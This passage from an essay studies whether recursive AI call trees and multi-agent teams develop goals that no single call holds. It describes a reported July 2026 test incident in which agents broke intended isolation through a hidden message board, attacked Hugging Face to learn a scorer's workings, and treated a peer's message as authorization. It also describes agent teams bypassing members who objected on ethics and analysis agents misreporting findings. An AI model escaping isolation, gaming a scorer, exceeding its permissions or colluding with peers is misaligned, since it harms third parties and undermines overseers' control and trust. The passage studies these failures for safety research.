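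Ehrlich and Blackman say that requiring each delegating agent to describe the work it will keep guarantees that delegation ends, even without a depth limit. This would be true if the work came in countable units and every agent in a chain kept at least one, because a chain given n units could contain at most n agents. But the rule requires only a description of the retained work, so an agent could keep something trivial, such as checking the spelling. An agent could also avoid the rule by splitting its task into two parallel parts, one of them nearly the whole task. Ehrlich and Blackman observed no runaway delegation, but they tested the system on OOLONG, where levels of recursion beyond the first had added little for GPT-5.

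The rule resembles Christiano's requirement that each sub-question be simpler than its parent. However, it limits the amount of work an agent passes down but not the amount of information, so a narrow task could still come with a long and persuasive text.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in tens of thousands of parallel runs, with reduced safeguards. It intended the agents to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and used an unauthorized shared message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

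The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment apart from free computing credits.

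METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary for Redwood, adds that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or resources that the group could share.

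OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also points to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The effort did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI had launched these agents separately, each with its own task, so they exchanged messages as peers rather than as a call tree with a root agent waiting for an answer. OpenAI gives agents tools for delegating to one another in only a fraction of its runs, and these agents collaborated on the board without using those tools.

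A partial hierarchy formed on the board. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the first agent. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Unlike sub-calls, these agents already had tasks of their own and could read messages meant for others. The arrangement was closer to strong HCH, which allows direct conversation and shared memory, than to weak HCH.

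Goals spread among agents along with the assignments. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent recognized that its next action was outside its task and paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Wentworth's catchy message would work in a similar way. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics.

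Experiments on call trees usually assume context isolation, because the harness decides what each call receives. The unauthorized messaging incident shows that isolation can fail when agents have tools with side effects that other agents can see. OpenAI believes the messaging came from training in which models learned to work in teams. If so, training models to delegate could make them harder to isolate.

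The incident happened during a test, and the same models might behave differently in a product. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure on this test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt.

### A call tree that read the transcripts

METR's investigators did use call trees. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave them to analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits.

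One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a deceptive act without making the deception clear. A second agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the act.

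The people at the root could check only part of this because the reports were long, hard to follow, and often did not highlight the most important findings. METR therefore had to rely on much that it could not verify. It also could not rule out deliberate deception, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. METR thinks that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents. It did not compare nested trees with single agents, so the errors may have come from the model's poor judgment rather than the way it divided the work.

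## What the evidence shows about emergent goal pursuit

METR's analysis agents adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Each call may have been lenient in the same way, or the tree as a whole may have been steering toward a mild report, and the finished reports would look the same in either case.

### Criteria and an experiment

Three criteria separate emergent goal pursuit from other failures. First, the outcome must recur when an experimenter rewords the question and resamples the calls, which rules out accidents. Second, the tree must reach the outcome by another route when the experimenter blocks the usual one. A fixed error or a lost instruction would not adapt in this way. Third, no call may pursue the outcome when it runs alone, because otherwise the goal belongs to the model and not to the tree.

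The school trip can serve as a test if the experimenter asks about it at several bus prices without saying whether the school hopes to go. If a bus costs b dollars, the correct total is 5b + 1,080, but a tree that omits the teachers gives 4b + 1,080.

| Price per bus | Correct total | Total without the teachers | A tree that seeks approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 | $2,830 | $2,480 | Under $3,000 |
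| $400 | $3,080 | $2,680 | Under $3,000 |
| $450 | $3,330 | $2,880 | Under $3,000 |
| $500 | $3,580 | $3,080 | Under $3,000 |

At $400, the forgetful tree and the approval-seeking tree both wrongly answer yes. At $500, the forgetful tree correctly answers no, but the approval-seeking tree still answers yes.

The experimenter then includes the teachers in the handoff so that the tree can't omit them by forgetting. This corrects a forgetful tree, but a tree that sought approval for the trip would find another way to get it, such as assuming a group discount that nobody had offered. Rewording the question as "Does the trip cost more than $3,000?" tests whether the model simply tends to answer yes. A model with that tendency would now reject the trip, whereas an approval-seeking tree would answer no.

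Everything a tree does comes from some call responding to some input, so a long enough search would always find a call that tipped the result. The single-call test should therefore check whether a call favours approval when its input does not already lean that way. The experimenter can do this by giving the root correct answers from both branches and giving each sub-call a complete, neutral handoff.

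### A formal definition of a collective agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses the idea of compensation to define a collective agent. A group is a collective agent if assuming that it rationally pursues a goal correctly predicts its joint behaviour, including after someone changes the circumstances. The definition doesn't depend on what the members think or intend.

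Jørgensen and colleagues take their main example from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. An actor picks the action that a critic scores highest, and the critic is trained only to predict the reward accurately. Suppose action A earns a reward 30% of the time and action B 80%. The critic learns to score them 0.3 and 0.8, so the actor picks B. If an experimenter raises A's rate to 90%, the critic's scores change and the actor switches to A. Together the two maximize the reward, although the actor responds only to the scores and the critic's training doesn't favor high rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent maximizing the reward is a valid simplified model of the pair.

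Two simple parts can therefore, in principle, form a system with a goal that neither part has. Christiano's example has a similar structure, with one call that describes the user's values and another that finds the best behaviour according to them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) has a similar structure in its training method for recursive agents, in which the model writes criteria for a subtask and scores the child's output against them. The paper reports that an untrained model writes misaligned criteria, and that using its scores as rewards helps little. Training on bad criteria could give a tree an aim that no user had requested.

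Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a theorem that rules out collective agency in some cases. They set aside trivial agents, since anything counts as pursuing a goal that every action satisfies equally well. The theorem shows that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay the same no matter how the rest of the situation changes, provided that the simplified model keeps all the information the group acts on.

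A language model's weights are normally fixed while a tree runs, but that isn't enough for the theorem to rule out goal pursuit in call trees, because a fixed model can still read a new bus price and respond to it. A tree that invented a larger discount whenever the price rose could have a fixed policy and still meet all three criteria. On this reading, the formal definition would identify such a tree only if the analysis also covered how training would have changed the weights.

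The researchers tried their method on a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries that vote on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted each country's new level by treating the country as one agent. Compared with assuming no change, this reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote decided the level, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen's vote did. An experimenter could do the same with a call tree by fitting a single goal to its answers at some bus prices and testing whether that goal predicts its answers at others. The researchers suggest applying the framework to groups of language models but did not try it.

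### Coordination without communication

Tests on language models have mostly measured coordination, which is easier to detect than a goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they needed to take different roles.

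Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The analysis uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Vₜ is the group's error in round t and Xₖ is agent k's guess in that round, one of the scores is

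S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ; Vₜ₊₁).

S is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do, even with their contributions added up. Another score measures synergy between two agents, which is the information about their next guesses that is available only by combining both current guesses.

Scores like these can be positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up the agents' identities. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved its individual pattern but broke its alignment with the others. Riedl also adjusted for trends and compared the groups with a baseline that had no synergy between agents.

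About 3.5% of the groups had an S score significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The pooled results were still highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), and the corrected median was above zero with all three prompts. This is evidence of a tendency across many groups, but it is not enough to identify any particular group as coordinated.

The link to performance was weak. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents have in common) predicted success on its own, but the two together did (p = 0.014). The evidence for a positive S was strongest with the plain prompt, but the groups' guesses jointly predicted the next error reliably only when agents were instructed to think about others.

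S can be high even if no agent takes account of the others. Suppose ten agents' guesses vary independently, but all ten overcorrect so strongly in response to the feedback that a total that is too high is always followed by one that is too low, and vice versa. The direction of the group's error then predicts the next direction perfectly, which provides 1 bit of information. One agent's guess predicts it about 60% of the time, which provides 0.03 bits, so S is about 0.7. Riedl's extra checks are meant to remove effects like this, and he reports that the result still holds. In any case, the groups were not pursuing a goal of their own, because the prompt told every agent to hit the target.

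Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as a general test. In their view, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries separately. This makes claims of emergence possible to refute, but an honest call tree also passes the test. Suppose the bus cost and the admission cost are each equally likely to be high or low, and the school cannot afford the trip only if both are high. The two answers together settle whether the school can afford the trip, providing 0.81 bits of information. Either answer alone provides 0.31 bits, and by a common method of counting overlap these are the same 0.31 bits. The other 0.5 bits are synergy, and they come from the root doing what the school asked.

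Riedl and Rosas also argue that cloned or perfectly synchronized parts can supply only redundant information. Synergy is still possible among copies of Hugh or calls to the same model, because they receive different questions, and under the theory, differences in context can differentiate the parts.

### Preferences that appear only in groups

Some populations of models settle on an outcome that nobody requested. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. Each member of a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if their letters matched. Each copy remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds.

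The populations agreed on some letters much more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed no significant preference on its first choice. The researchers looked for the cause in games with only two letters and found that a model could react differently to equivalent histories. After two failed encounters in a particular order, one model chose M 84.8% of the time. When M and Q were swapped throughout the same history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

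A test with an empty memory would therefore have missed the preference, which appeared in single calls when the model was given realistic histories. Emergence here means that the group created the conditions in which a hidden tendency mattered. If an experimenter tests a tree's calls separately without giving them inputs like those they would receive in the tree, too many behaviors will look emergent.

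The populations also showed something close to compensation. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) describes populations of Llama 3.1 agents that abandoned an established letter for a preferred one without any agent promoting it. The paper responds to critics who attributed the results to the models' training data, and argues that training data alone can hardly explain a collective bias that single agents lack. But returning to a preferred state is weaker evidence of a goal than finding a new route to it, and these agents could only choose a letter.

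Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how such preferences depend on the size of the population. They measured four models' response probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate populations too large to run directly. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a single agent's preference, or create one where none existed. A single Llama agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". For some models and words the outcome was certain with two agents, while for others it became certain only at around 10,000. An experiment with four Llama agents would have missed the reversal, so conclusions drawn from small trees may not hold for large ones.

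*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes experiments that control the bias of single models directly, by changing the probability of particular output tokens. To check a test for emergent goals, researchers could use this technique to plant a tendency of known strength in every call and see whether the test correctly traces it to the calls.

The members of these populations are peers that meet repeatedly, unlike the calls in a call tree. With context isolation, a sub-call usually answers once and ends, so it has no history of encounters to react to.

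### Teams that work around objectors

Teams that divide up a job are a closer comparison. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to one model working alone and to a team of copies with different roles. (A different research group built the steering agent.) Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals in situations where US regulators had taken action against real companies. The other two were to write software, such as a program to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more views.

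With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than the single model on the business goal but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or the single model wrote them also found an ethics gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for the single model. About a fifth of the gap in the automated scores came from the single model refusing more often.

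When an agent refused to take part or raised an ethical concern, the others on its team stopped emailing it and passed the work among themselves, so the proposal still got written. This looks like compensation, but the goal was in the prompt. From reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues conclude that ethical constraints disappeared when a manager divided the task, because agents with narrow jobs considered only what their instructions mentioned. If so, this is subgoal drift that consistently favoured the business goal, because that goal was in every sub-task and the constraints were not.

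The gap in ethics scores between a team and a single agent depends on the model, and a newer model does not always narrow it. On the 0–1 ethics scale, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 reduced the gap from 0.483 to 0.045 in the business proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the news task, the team and the single agent improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.142. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap.

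### What zero cases would prove

None of these studies tests a recursive call tree against the three criteria. A brief search found no published study that does, but one may exist. Research on recursion has concentrated on task performance. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), for example, describes training a model to decide when to delegate to new instances of itself, how to word the sub-tasks and how to combine the results. Zhang and colleagues mainly report answer scores and costs for Recursive Language Models. If buses cost $350, answer scores would not reveal that a tree was seeking approval for the school trip, because approval would be the right answer.

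Suppose someone runs the experiment and finds no cases in 300 independent runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The result would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a case, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

A limit of 1% for small trees says little about large ones. If a case can start in any call with probability r, the chance of at least one in a tree of N calls is

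1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

If emergent goal pursuit occurs in one call in a million, a tree of a million calls has a 63% chance of at least one case. For that chance to be below 5%, the rate per call, r, would have to be under one in 19 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58 million calls without a case. But 300 runs of the five-call school trip contain only 1,500 calls, so finding no cases in them would show only that r is below about one in 500. MAKER made over three million calls, but its steps gave the model no opportunity to pursue a competing goal.

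The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that investigators would recognize every case. If the 300 runs were ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the tendency depended entirely on the task, there would be only ten independent observations and the limit would be 26% of tasks. If the 300 runs were independent but investigators recognized only one case in ten, the limit would rise from 1% to 10%. If a benchmark scores only answers, investigators may have almost no chance of recognizing a case, and runs without a detected case would then be almost no evidence that the tendency is rare, however many there were.

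A constant rate per call is a doubtful assumption because it describes lapses that start within a single call, while emergent goal pursuit depends on how calls affect one another. Ten agents that can all exchange messages form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500, so a 100-fold increase in agents produces an 11,100-fold increase in pairs. In a tree with context isolation, only parents and children exchange text, so 1,000 calls have 999 links. Finding no goal pursuit among isolated calls therefore can't be extrapolated to a system with shared memory by adjusting only for the number of calls.

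### How real systems differ from HCH

Even a good experiment on language models would be evidence about HCH only to the extent that the two are alike.

| | HCH | Systems that researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | No fixed limit | Usually one to five levels |
| Source of behaviour | A person's own judgment | Imitation of text, then reinforcement learning |
| Copies | One person throughout | Often one model, sometimes several |
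| Tools and memory | None in weak HCH, shared memory in strong HCH | Code, files and often web access |
| Contact between siblings | None in weak HCH, conversation in strong HCH | Ranges from none to shared message boards |
| Inputs | Any question, possibly including attacks | Mostly harmless benchmark questions |

The evidence is too reassuring because the trees tested are shallower than HCH. *EffGen* (2026), a system for small models, has a default limit of three levels of sub-agents, and Recursive Language Models have rarely gone deeper. If trees have thresholds like those Flint and colleagues found in populations, they could look safe until they reach the depth at which behaviour changes.

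The evidence from language models overstates the risk of emergent goal pursuit in HCH, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching an outcome, which can teach it to get around obstacles. HCH's copies of a person have no such training, but they would all still share that person's ambitions and loyalties.

Experiments that mix models understate the risk from copying. A tree in which GPT-5 calls GPT-5-mini is less like HCH than a tree with one set of weights, where identical copies may be able to coordinate without communicating. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The agents do best if both choose 1, but if both have chosen 0, neither gains by changing alone. Agents that only respond to each other's choice can therefore stay at 0, whereas a single agent choosing for both would always pick 1. Two agents will act like that single agent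 if each assumes the other will choose whatever is best for both, and copies of one mind have good reason to assume this.

Evidence from agents with tools and lasting memory overstates the risk for weak HCH, which has neither. An agent with a bad goal can do more damage when it can run code or leave files for other agents. Strong HCH also has shared memory, so this evidence applies to it more directly.

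The evidence also overstates the risk for weak HCH because it involves contact between siblings. The preferences for certain letters and the teams that cut out objectors both required agents to deal with one another as peers. In weak HCH, siblings could not bypass a sub-call that refused to help, although its parent could ignore its answer.

The evidence is too reassuring because few benchmark questions contain text meant to corrupt the reader, whereas HCH might encounter such text in a question or produce it in one of its own branches. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always promoted a rival to the letter a population had agreed on, the whole population switched once there were enough of these agents. A test without them would not have shown how easily the agreement could break down.

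The evidence is biased in both directions, and the biases do not cancel out. Most of the troubling results come from systems with peer contact, tools and reinforcement learning, so they overstate the danger to weak HCH. The reassuring results understate it because most of them come from shallow trees with harmless inputs.

### Two readings of the July 2026 incident

In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together toward something OpenAI had not asked for. This makes the attack a natural candidate for emergent goal pursuit, but it only partly meets the criteria. The agents did get around obstacles. They found a way to communicate despite the intended isolation, and when tasks were impossible, they looked for other ways to satisfy the scorer. Recurrence is harder to judge because the agents shared a message board, which makes about 700 agents closer to one case than to 700.

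The single-agent criterion is the most doubtful. OpenAI had given every agent a test to pass, and learning how the scorer worked would help it pass. The accounts by METR and OpenAI do not settle the matter. To do that, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks without the board. If single agents still went after the scorer, they got only help and encouragement from the board. If they did not, the incident would be much stronger evidence that a group can develop an aim its members lack.

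On one reading of the incident, a tree of well-behaved calls stays well behaved unless someone adds a channel between siblings, powerful tools or training that rewards results however they are achieved. The July agents had all of these or something close to them. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 gives this reading some support, as does the fact that researchers have traced most failures to a goal in a prompt, a missing constraint or a tendency in single calls.

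The other reading is that call trees are still too shallow and weak to show whether composition is benign. This fits the evidence better, because supporting the claim that composition is benign would require looking for emergent goals in call trees and finding none, and most of the existing evidence is scores on answers. In the news task, teams of the newer model also still behaved worse than a single copy of it, although both had improved.

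The school trip experiment could help decide between them. Researchers would increase the depth of the tree while keeping the model, the prompts and the isolation the same. If composition is benign, wrongful approvals should be no more common at any depth than expected from the error rate of single calls. If the excess grew with depth and persisted as researchers blocked one route after another, that would be evidence that the tree had acquired a goal.
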